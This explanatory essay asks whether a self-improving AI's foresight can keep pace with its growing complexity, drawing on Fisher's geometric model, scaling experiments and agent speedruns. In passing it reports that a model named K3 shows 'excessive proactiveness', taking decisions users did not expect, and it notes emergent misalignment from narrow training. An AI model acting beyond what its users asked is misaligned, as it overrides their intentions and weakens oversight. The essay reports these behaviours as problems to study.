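# Whether a self-improving AI's foresight grows as fast as its own complexity

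## The argument and the reply

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a still better one. The idea goes back at least to *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), in which the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. AI companies now use their models for much of the engineering of their next models, so how far this process can go has become a practical question.

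A *self-improver* is an AI system, or a team of them, that designs its own next version, called its *successor*. Its success depends partly on its *foresight*, the ability to tell before trying a change whether it will help and what else it will alter. It also depends on the system's *complexity*, the number of interacting parts or properties a change can affect. Foresight should rise from version to version. Complexity may rise too, and if it rises faster, each round of improvement will be harder than the last. The reason to take that possibility seriously comes from evolutionary biology.

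### What complexity does to blind changes

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random mutation is to improve an organism that has to fit its surroundings in many respects at once. He pictured the organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. The best possible combination of traits is a point at distance z from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

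If r is tiny, the chance of helping is close to one half. If r is more than twice z, the mutation overshoots whatever its direction, so the chance is zero. Between those extremes, the chance depends on n, the number of traits. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a reading group at Ghent University, gives the derivation. Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the best point. The mutation brings the organism closer by about r cos θ − r²/2z. The first term is movement in the right direction, and the second is what the organism loses by moving sideways. So the mutation helps when cos θ is greater than r/2z.

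In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one that matters. The values of cos θ follow a bell curve around zero whose typical width is 1/√n, which gives the formula

P(the change helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The approximation is already very good at n = 10. For an organism at distance z = 1 and mutations of size r = 0.2, it gives these chances:

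| Number of properties n | r√n / 2z | Chance that a random change helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Smaller changes are more likely to help, but they make less progress. With 10,000 properties, cutting r to 0.02 brings the chance that a change helps back to 16%, but the average helpful change then covers about 0.01% of the remaining distance, compared with about 1% with 100 properties.

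In 2000 the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr used Fisher's probability to estimate the speed of adaptation. He accounted for the fact that chance often eliminates a helpful mutation before it can spread through a population, especially when its benefit is small. In Orr's model the distance z shrinks, per mutation, at a rate of about (2r²/n) · M(x) · z, where x is the quantity r√n/2z from Fisher's formula and M is a function that falls as x rises. Increasing n therefore slows adaptation both directly and by lowering M. Orr called this slowing the *cost of complexity*. As n rises, fewer mutations help, and both the helpful mutations and the subset that spread bring smaller gains. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) summarizes Orr's estimate that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n.

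Part of that slowdown occurs only in populations, which can lose improvements by chance. An engineer who tests every change perfectly and keeps every good one avoids those losses, but Fisher's geometry still applies. Even with the best step size, the expected gain per blind trial is roughly 0.2z/n, so a system with a hundred times as many properties needs about a hundred times as many trials for the same gain.

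It is less clear how much this cost affects real organisms. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, found little evidence either way and thought Orr's prediction surprising enough to test against several modified models. Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, which is doubtful. The cost is smaller in modular organisms, where a mutation affects only some traits, and the data suggest that many organisms are modular. Jones, in *On the Origin of Complexity*, describes an analysis of yeast, nematode worms and mice in which most mutations affected a small fraction of traits. Genes that influenced more traits also had stronger effects on each one, and the researchers concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest. Helpful mutations were still rarer in complex organisms, as Fisher had argued. More recently, *Gene-level complexity explains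 genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* reported a closer match with Fisher's model when complexity is measured for each gene than when each species gets a single label. The cost can also change form when the target moves. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that more complex organisms take larger steps when the target is moving, but smaller ones when it is fixed.

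For an engineered system, n should count only the properties that a given change can disturb, which may be far fewer than the system has.

### The argument in steps

Nobody builds aircraft or software by random mutation, and Fisher's formula shows why design does better. A change helps when cos θ exceeds r/2z, and that threshold does not contain n at all. What falls with n is how well a change points in the right direction *by luck*. A designer who knows roughly which way to go does not depend on luck. The argument about self-improvement starts from here:

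1. In a system with many properties that must all stay right, blind changes rarely help, and they help less often and by less as the number of properties grows.
2. Designers escape this cost because they look ahead. They choose changes they expect to help, and they avoid changes with bad *side effects*, meaning changes in properties they did not aim at.
3. Looking ahead requires understanding how the parts of the system affect one another.
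4. As a system improves, it tends to acquire more parts and properties that a change can affect.
5. So the escape lasts only while the designer's understanding keeps up with the design. If understanding falls behind, the designer's changes become more and more like blind ones.

The weak points are steps 3 and 4. Step 3 may be too demanding, since people often find out what a change does by trying it. Step 4 is a tendency with exceptions. Engineers sometimes improve a system by simplifying it or by running the same design on more hardware. Step 5 describes what would happen if understanding fell behind, but gives no reason to think that it will.

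Critics usually accept most of this argument but reply that a self-improver's ability to design machines rises along with the difficulty of the work. Each better successor takes over the design work and understands more than its predecessor did, whereas human engineers' brains stay the same when they take on a harder machine.

That is true, but it shows only that understanding grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version raises the self-improver's understanding by 10% and the complexity it has to cope with by 20%. After ten versions, its understanding is 2.6 times its starting level, and the complexity is 6.2 times its starting level. Each successor is a better designer than the last but is further behind the complexity it faces. If the two percentages were swapped, the self-improver would pull steadily ahead. The reply is true in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which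 one we are in.

The way the parts interact matters too. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so a designer who had to keep track of every pair would need about four times the understanding for twice the parts. In a modular system most of those pairs never interact, and the understanding needed might grow only in proportion to the number of parts. Whether growing understanding keeps up with complexity depends on how fast each grows, so the optimist and the pessimist both need an assumption about rates. The optimist could use what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

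### Early statements of both sides

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains both sides of the dispute but does not fully connect them. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But he also held that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, to design the first such machine. This is step 3 of the argument, applied to the human designers. He did not ask how much more the first machine would have to understand to design the second.

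The best-known sceptical statement is the 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence by about 2045. They argued that the necessary software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a *complexity brake* slows progress towards that understanding. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that studying natural systems keeps requiring more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example is the brain. They say evolution has shaped each of its circuits individually, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of excerpts and argument maps, includes the further argument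 that science advances irregularly and big conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule.

In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts sets out the essay as a numbered argument. On that reading, there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows the first and third, and duplication fails because a brain scan is of little use without knowing how the brain's parts behave. AI Impacts judged that the essay gave too little support for its claims about speed for anyone to evaluate them. Predicting when the software will arrive would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, because knowing that progress is slow and has far to go is not enough to give a date.

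Kurzweil answered within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), which opens with the complaint that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title his essay parodied. Kurzweil's main point was about description length, a different sense of complexity from the one in Fisher's model. The brain's design has to fit in a genome that compresses to some tens of millions of bytes, so evolution cannot have specified every circuit separately, and much of the brain must repeat a few patterns. This is a good answer to the claim that there are endless separate facts to learn, but a weaker one to the problem of improving the design, because a short description can still be hard to edit safely. One mutation in a compact genome can alter many traits, which is the situation Fisher started from.

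Others denied that anyone needed the understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. That may be true, but a faithful copy of a brain is only as good as the original. Someone who wants a better one has to change the copy and work out which changes will help.

Companies have trained very capable language models without a science of cognition, contrary to Allen and Greaves's claim that software must wait for one. The complexity brake could still apply to improving a system that already exists. Understanding can also make a subject simpler, as one of Kling's readers objected, citing Newton. Another reader answered that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there.

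Users of the forum LessWrong had the same dispute in 2011, in terms closer to the self-improver's case. *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?* took its title from a finding by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who had mapped the connections between the components of various technologies and found that the more complex technologies improved more slowly. This bears on step 5 more directly than anything in biology, because the engineers were looking ahead and complexity still slowed them. The post also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who compared minds to cities and argued that both do best to improve gradually, because "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". A commenter replied that in those cases human brains of a constant level were attempting harder things, whereas "with AI the brain increases as the complexity increases". Someone answered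 that increasing the brain is itself a complicated problem. Another participant asked how much of the slowdown engineers could avoid by building in modules, and someone else asked whether any mathematical description of the process took its own complexity into account, but nobody in the exchange produced one.

A second post from that year, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, asked why we should think that an intelligence at any level can cope with its own complexity. The post granted that intelligence has advantages over evolution: it pursues goals, thinks ahead, and can make leaps where every small step would make things worse. But the post compared intelligence to a searchlight, and the discoveries it has to find to objects that lie further and further apart. For an explosion, each increase in intelligence would have to lengthen the beam by more than the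 distance to the next discovery grows. The post called this assumption unreasonable, but did not measure either the beam or the distances.

Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) revives the brake argument and applies it to today's AI laboratories. Lambert agrees that models now help to improve models, but he expects friction to keep the overall trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential. One of his reasons is a version of Fisher's problem. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at tasks outside the target. His evidence comes from experience of how laboratories work,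 and it describes the agents of early 2026. A model that learned to foresee the side effects of a change on other tasks would remove this particular friction.

### The questions to settle

The dispute has lasted this long partly because people have argued about the outcome before agreeing on what it depends on. The order of the questions below matters because the answer to each affects how to ask the next.

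1. *What does the designer have to understand?* A modern AI has a recipe (the code, data and settings used to train it) and weights (the numbers that training produces). The recipe is far shorter, and a self-improver that only has to understand the recipe has a much easier job.
2. *How much foresight does a change need, and how much of it can testing replace?* If experiments are cheap and reliable, a designer with modest foresight can go a long way.
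3. *Does a better designer gain enough design ability?* This is the question of rates for a single step, from one version to its successor.
4. *Do the gains compound or fade over many versions?* A self-improver can keep up for a few rounds and then fall behind.
5. *Which limits can anyone prove?* Some results in logic and computer science restrict how well a system can predict itself, or prove that its successor is better, and a restriction of that kind would not go away as the system became more capable.
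6. *What do measurements show?* Researchers can test how well current models predict the results of experiments, and how well they understand the workings of other models.

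## Decide what the designer has to understand

Early writers on recursive self-improvement pictured an AI that reads and rewrites its own source code. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Lambert in Interconnects, defined a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In such a system the code is the mind, so the designer has only the code to understand.

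Today, the designer might have to understand any of three things: the recipe that engineers write, the weights that training produces from it, or the organisation of people, software agents and machines that does the work. "The complexity of the system" is ambiguous unless we specify which of the three it refers to.

### Weights, recipe and organisation

The weights are the easiest to count. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Kimi (2026). Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training it took about two months on 4,000 processors. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts text better, so nobody chooses any of them by hand.

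Recipes can be very short. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes a complete small chatbot by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has about 8,000 lines of code and costs about $100 to train. The recipes of leading models are longer and mostly secret. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with its data recipe.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides the best public figures. It describes six models and releases nearly everything that went into them: 17 code repositories, 21.6 terabytes of training data and logs from 58 training runs. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, so the data are almost thirty times as large. A recipe is therefore shorter than the weights only if we count the instructions for producing the data and leave out the data themselves.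 That is reasonable, because engineers mostly work with the instructions. But software pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of the training data, too many for anyone to have read them all, and unread text can still affect the result.

The organisation is the hardest to measure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), though that includes sales staff as well as researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Software agents are a growing part of such organisations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up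 from less than one before June.

### The case for understanding only the recipe

A self-improver needs to know what will happen if it changes the training recipe, but not what any particular weight does, because training sets the weights. Two models in *K2-Horizon* show how much training determines. The 32-billion model has almost 26 billion more weights than the 7-billion model, yet their main published settings for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, differ in only five numbers. Four describe the network's shape, and the fifth is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

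People can also predict some effects of a recipe without looking inside the weights. The K2 team set learning rates with a rule fitted to models of different sizes, and chose its data mixture by predicting scores at full scale. Four of the models were trained with the same recipe on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team plotted each model's *loss*, its error in predicting text, as a fraction of its final loss, and the four curves were nearly identical. This shows that the shape of the curve is predictable, but it doesn't show how low the loss will go.

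Some steps act on the weights directly, but even these do not require anyone to understand the weights. For example, the K2 team averaged several saved copies of a model into one and merged separately trained versions in a few minutes.

Better design and training can also improve a model without making it bigger. Kimi credits changes in architecture, training and data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same 2.8 trillion weights. The difference came from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

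### Small changes with wide effects

A designer can know a recipe without knowing what it will produce. As with a compact genome, one small edit can change many things. The K2 team ran into this several times. Its recipe for teaching mathematics used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds at a task. In the smallest model this caused "entropy collapse", meaning that the model's answers lost their variety and left few different behaviours to strengthen. The team worked around this by alternating mathematics with coding. Extensive training on long tasks also made the small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models needed an extra stage of training to correct it.

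In a subtler case, Moonshot trained K3 with an emphasis on long, difficult tasks and lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. K3 may make decisions the user did not expect when it runs into a minor problem or an unclear request. In more alarming examples, researchers found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

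Even pre-training was less predictable than those matching curves suggest. The K2 team counted "spikes", or sudden jumps in the loss, and found between 33 and 509 per model among the four that shared a recipe. Architecture may explain some of that difference, since the model with the fewest spikes had a different design from the other three. The usual warning sign, a measure of how strongly training is pulling on the weights, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. The team rewound its largest model's training run by more than 250 steps on 40 occasions.

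Yet the team did not need to foresee the spikes, because a monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a saved copy when the loss stayed too high. That worked because a spike shows up in the loss at once. Excessive proactiveness, by contrast, shows up when someone gives the model an unclear task, which may happen only after release. So a designer can ignore how the weights work only as long as tests reveal any unexpected behavior before it does harm.

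### Are recipes getting harder to manage?

Lambert thinks so. In Interconnects he lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must keep improving models, each round of improvement must make the next one bigger, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to weaken all three, and calls the result *lossy self-improvement*. The first friction is the difficulty of satisfying many measures at once, especially late in post-training. He adds that a model that looks more accurate on paper is often no more useful to its users. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better network designs, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

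His second friction is the diminishing returns from adding more agents in parallel, and his third is the politics of allocating computing power. He argues that early gains from agents come from local improvements that cost less than $1 million a day, but companies are unlikely to let agents experiment on their own with billions of dollars of equipment.

The K2 team's experience supports Lambert on post-training. In pre-training, five numbers were enough to move from one model size to another, but the recipes differed most between sizes in post-training. For the largest model, the team trained five specialist versions, merged them and then trained the result on demonstrations. For the two middle-sized small models, the team trained coding from a version already trained on mathematics, because that had worked better. The smallest model needed its own sequence of stages.

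There is good evidence on the other side too, mostly from pre-training. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 to train on 32 chips over a week. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score for about $73, using eight chips for three hours. Newer chips explain part of the saving, but the code was still short. Designers can also remove parts of a recipe, as K3's designers did when they replaced one method of sharing work between parts of the network with another that removed a sensitive setting.

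The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, is evidence for both sides. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) traces the record from 45 minutes to 3 minutes by January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. A short program kept getting faster, but it did so by accumulating tricks, and each new one has to work with the others. The post lists about a dozen that were in place before the final 20% reduction.

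AI agents now compete in a version of this contest that allows changes only to the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and a few related settings. The aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in the spring, and that the better one cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This 2% gain took about 14,000 processor-hours.

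Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later tested 18 models on the same kind of task. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result by then was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of that gap, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 ran for much longer, but it had already closed 41% in its first 24 hours.

So agents have become much better at improving a recipe since Lambert wrote. But the contest measures one number on one small model, which is the kind of task he already expected them to do well. The main dispute is still whether they can keep many properties right at once, as post-training requires.

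### When nobody understands the whole

A self-improver could be a group of thousands of copies of one model rather than a single mind, with each copy responsible for part of the recipe. Human science already makes progress without anyone understanding all of it. Each copy would have to understand its own part and how the other parts depend on it. The recipe could then outgrow any one copy's understanding, as long as the group could add copies and the parts did not interact too much.

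*K2-Horizon* gives a small example of dividing the work. The team trained five specialist versions of the model separately, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged them. The merged model kept most of each specialist's gains, but the team still had to examine it as a whole. Tests exposed weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software, which the team fixed with a final round of training.

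That remaining work limits how much extra copies can help. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of a job can be split among N workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose that 90% of the work can be split. Ten workers then make it about 5 times as fast, a hundred make it about 9 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than 10 times as fast. Lambert describes a similar limit for people who manage AI agents. A researcher can find work for three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI models to have the same problem when they manage agents. But the limit depends on p, the share of the work that can be split, so a designer that could also split up the planning and checking would raise it.

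Research may be hard to split because, as OpenAI describes it, it is a chain of steps, from designing an improvement to testing it at scale and building it into the main training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Agents do more of every kind of work than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output. Their performance is also uneven. In November OpenAI reported that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An organisation with such agents would finish the easy steps quickly and then wait for the hard ones.

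Copies also tend to miss the same things. Suppose a reviewer fails to notice a harmful side effect 30% of the time. Five reviewers who make independent mistakes will all miss it only 0.24% of the time, but five copies with identical blind spots will all miss it 30% of the time. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they can look at different evidence and use different methods, but their combined foresight still does not grow in proportion to their number.

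### Four kinds of foresight

Whoever the designer is, there are four different things it might foresee about a change:

1. *Direction* is whether the change will help at all. The K2 team tried halving the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, on three small models. Loss on the training text fell in all three. Loss on text the models had not trained on fell in two and rose slightly in the third. On this evidence the team halved the batch it had planned for its largest model.
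2. *Size* is how much the change will help. A designer needs this to choose between changes when it cannot afford to make them all. Predicting full-scale scores for different mixtures of data is foresight of this kind.
3. *Side effects* are what else the change will alter, like the loops that came from training small models on long tasks.
4. *The successor's behaviour* is what the new system will do in situations that nobody tried, including when it designs a successor of its own. Excessive proactiveness is a mild example in a chatbot, but it would matter more in a system with control over the next training run.

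A designer can be good at some of these and bad at others. In Fisher's model, the loss from moving sideways grows with the square of the step's size, so a designer who knows which direction is an improvement but not the side effects can make small changes safely but can do damage with large ones.

The first two kinds are easier to get from the recipe alone, because small experiments can show how one score responds to a change. The other two depend on what training has put into the weights, and nobody may have thought to look there.

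### Comparing like with like

This step goes wrong when someone compares foresight about one object with the complexity of another. Nobody designs weights one at a time, so a growing number of weights doesn't show that designers' understanding is falling behind. DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of early 2025, had 671 billion weights, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and K3 has about four times as many. The recipe need not have become four times as complicated, so designers could have kept up without a fourfold growth in understanding. The number of weights isn't a reliable guide to ability either. Scores in *JFinBench* generally rose with size across nine open models, but one DeepSeek model beat three others that were about twice as big.

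The speedrun doesn't prove that AI systems understand what they are building, as an optimist might conclude. Those agents foresaw, or at least found by skilful trial and error, how to make a small training recipe faster. That is little evidence about whether a much larger successor will follow its instructions, which depends on its weights. A rise in agent-workdays also doesn't mean that an organisation can foresee more, since it may only be trying more things.

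A fair test would measure foresight and complexity for the same object. For the recipe, it would compare how many settings affect one another with how well designers predict the full-scale results of their changes. For the weights, it would compare how many kinds of behaviour designers need to get right with how often a new model's behaviour surprises them.

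## Work out how much foresight a change needs, and what testing can replace

A self-improving AI that can test its ideas doesn't need complete foresight. How much it needs depends on how well it can predict a change's effects from a partial understanding, and how much of the rest it can learn from tests that take little time or compute.

### A designer in Fisher's model

Fisher's model has no designer, but it is easy to add one. The version below is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real AI system.

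Suppose a system has n equally important properties, all equally far from their best values, and the designer understands k of them. To understand a property here means to know which way to move it and how far. The designer adjusts those k properties and leaves the others alone. The best direction available to the designer then makes an angle with the ideal direction whose cosine is

c = √(k/n)

because the squared distance to the best point is spread evenly over n properties, and the designer can work on k of them. A step of length r in that direction changes the squared distance from z² to

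z² − 2rcz + r²

This is smallest when r = cz, and the distance left is then z√(1 − c²).

| Properties understood (k) | Properties in total (n) | c | Distance removed by the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 13% |

Understanding 25 properties helps a lot in the small system but hardly at all in the large one. To regain the 13%, the designer has to understand a hundred times as many. The share of properties understood must therefore stay constant, so foresight has to grow in proportion to complexity but no faster. The work needed to gain that foresight may have to grow faster, though, if each property takes longer to understand when it has more neighbours to interact with.

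A designer who understands only a few of a system's properties can still improve it much faster than blind trial and error. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) restates Fisher's conclusion that a random step has a reasonable chance of helping only if it is shorter than about z/√n, where z is the distance from the optimum and n is the number of properties. A designer who understands 25 properties can take a step up to ten times that long and still improve the system. The designer's best step gains more than 60 times as much as a blind trial does on average, whether the system has 100 properties or 10,000, because adding properties reduces both gains by about the same factor.

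The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect, because properties are rarely equally important. If 25 out of 10,000 account for a quarter of the squared distance, a designer who understands just those 25 gets the full 13%. It is also too optimistic, because once the designer has set those 25 properties to their best values, knowing about them brings no further gain, and the designer has to understand different ones to improve further.

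So far the step has disturbed nothing else. Now suppose it also shifts other properties at random, by a total distance s. Like Fisher's random mutations, this shift is nearly at right angles to the useful direction, so it adds about s² to the squared distance:

z² − 2rcz + r² + s²

The best step is still r = cz, which leaves z²(1 − c²) + s². That is an improvement only if the side effects, s, are smaller than cz. Otherwise, no step of any length helps. This limit is half the distance to the best point for a designer who understands 25 properties out of 100, and a twentieth of the distance for one who understands 25 out of 10,000.

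This assumes that the side effects stay the same size however small the step is, as they might when an engineer swaps one component for another or adds a stage of training. If the side effects shrink with the step, a small enough step always helps, but progress is slower. With side effects three times as large as the step, the designer who understood a quarter of the properties would gain 1.3% per step instead of 13%.

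### Direction without understanding

Training finds good values for billions of weights that nobody understands. It uses a *gradient*, a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. A method called backpropagation finds the whole list using a few times the computation needed to run the model once. In Fisher's model, following the gradient would lead straight to the best point, so c would equal 1 even if nobody knew what any property was for.

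Gradients are the main reason the number of weights is such a poor measure of the designer's task, but they have two limits. First, a gradient describes the slope only at the model's current position, and the slope changes as the model moves, so training has to take a great many small steps. Second, a gradient exists only for a goal that someone has turned into a number that changes smoothly with the weights. Loss in predicting text is such a goal, but "will not take liberties with an unclear request" is not, unless someone builds a measure of it. The recipe mostly has no gradient either, because there is no smooth path from one network design to another.

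When gradients are missing or too noisy, engineers can fall back on random search. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives the example of rewards that score only the final outcome of a language model's answer. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a method that works on models with billions of parameters, even though Fisher's geometry suggests that random search should be hopeless at that size. The paper also cites an earlier theoretical analysis in which the difficulty grew with the square of the number of parameters.

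Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored every copy on 800 problems. Then they moved the original model by an average of the 30 random changes, counting changes that scored above average positively and those below average negatively. The original kept improving, even though all 30 copies were worse than it for most of the training.

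This is Fisher's result with a way around it. Random changes in so many dimensions have nearly the same length, so they all lose about the same amount from moving sideways, and that common loss drops out when one compares the copies with each other. The differences that remain depend partly on how far each copy happened to move in a good direction. Averaging then keeps the movement the good copies share and cancels much of the rest. If α is the size of the update, d the number of weights and N the number of copies, the expected movement in the useful direction is at most α, and the useless movement is about

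α√((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that comes to about 15,000 units of useless movement for every useful one.

A ratio like that doesn't ruin the model, as it would if every weight mattered equally, so most directions in the space of weights must hardly affect the score. Dailey and colleagues describe this with an *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions in which the score curves sharply enough to matter, which can be far below the number of weights. The n that slows down a self-improver may therefore be much smaller than its number of weights.

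However, the method takes a lot of computation, because 500 rounds on 800 problems with 30 copies make 12 million attempts at a puzzle. It also needs changes that can be averaged, so it works for sets of numbers but not for rewrites of a program. The score covered only the puzzles, so 15,000 units of drift could have altered other behaviour without anyone noticing.

### Testing as a substitute for foresight

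For most changes to a recipe, the designer has to either predict the result or run the experiment. If tests were instant and complete and used no computing power, the designer could try everything and would not need foresight. Real experiments take time and computing power, and a designer with some foresight can save much of both by dropping ideas that look bad.

Suppose a share p of ideas would work, and the designer judges good and bad ideas alike correctly with probability q. If the designer tests only the ideas that look good, the average number of experiments for each success is

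1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − q)/q)

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) both report accuracy of about 77% for specially trained models, though on the slightly different task of picking the better of two ideas. At q = 77%, the filter cuts the experiments needed per success from 10 to 3.7 if 10% of ideas work, and from 100 to about 31 if only 1% work.

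Filtering cuts the number of experiments by a similar proportion in both cases, but the number still needed differs. Improvements get rarer as a system grows or as people use up the easy ones, so bad ideas make up a growing share of what passes a filter of fixed quality. To keep the number of experiments at 3.7 when the success rate drops to 1%, the designer would have to be right about 97% of the time. The error rate would have to fall from 23% to less than 3%, almost as steeply as the share of good ideas fell.

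A filter that is 77% accurate also throws away nearly a quarter of the good ideas. If 1% of ideas succeed, the designer has to think up about 130 for every success that gets through. Producing that many would exhaust a human team but is easy for a language model.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an AI agent set up by Karpathy ran 700 experiments on the training of a small language model in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. The agent had picked ideas it expected to work, so this rate already reflects some foresight. If a 77% filter worked just as well on these preselected ideas, finding one improvement would take about 11 experiments instead of 35.

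Karpathy hardly needed a filter to choose which changes to test. According to VentureBeat, each trial typically had five minutes on one processor, and the agent kept a change if the loss fell and undid it otherwise. When a run takes hours, even a poor filter is useful. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where a single run can take nine hours. Its predictions of which of two programs would do better were right only 61.5% of the time, but an agent that used such predictions to decide what to run reached good solutions six times as fast as one that ran everything, and considered 3.2 times as many candidates. It also helped that each prediction came with a confidence level, because the more confident predictions were more often right.

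Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *MLE-World* and trained a small model to predict everything a machine-learning program would print, including error messages and scores. An agent could then skip runs whose outcome looked certain, which saved 30–40% of the running time with little change in the quality of the results. Much of the benefit may come from predicting which programs will fail. In their data, 52% of the programs crashed and another 7% ran out of time, so a filter that only spotted broken programs would already save a lot of time.

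The model learned from about 500,000 earlier runs. For new programs on familiar tasks, its predicted output matched the real one 78% of the time. On three tasks it had not trained on, that fell to 53%. So testing made foresight possible more than it replaced it, and the predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar problems. This matters for a self-improving AI because it spends much of its time on problems nobody has tried before.

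### Small trials and scaling laws

Nobody can afford a full-scale training run for each idea. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what companies pay for before the final run: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that they never release. Most of the experiments use models much smaller than the planned one, so the designer needs some way to extrapolate the results to the larger model.

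The usual way is a *scaling law*, a formula for how loss falls as models grow. A common one is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where p is now the number of weights and d the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Engineers train a series of small models, find the values of the five constants that fit them best, and read off the loss of a large model they have not built.

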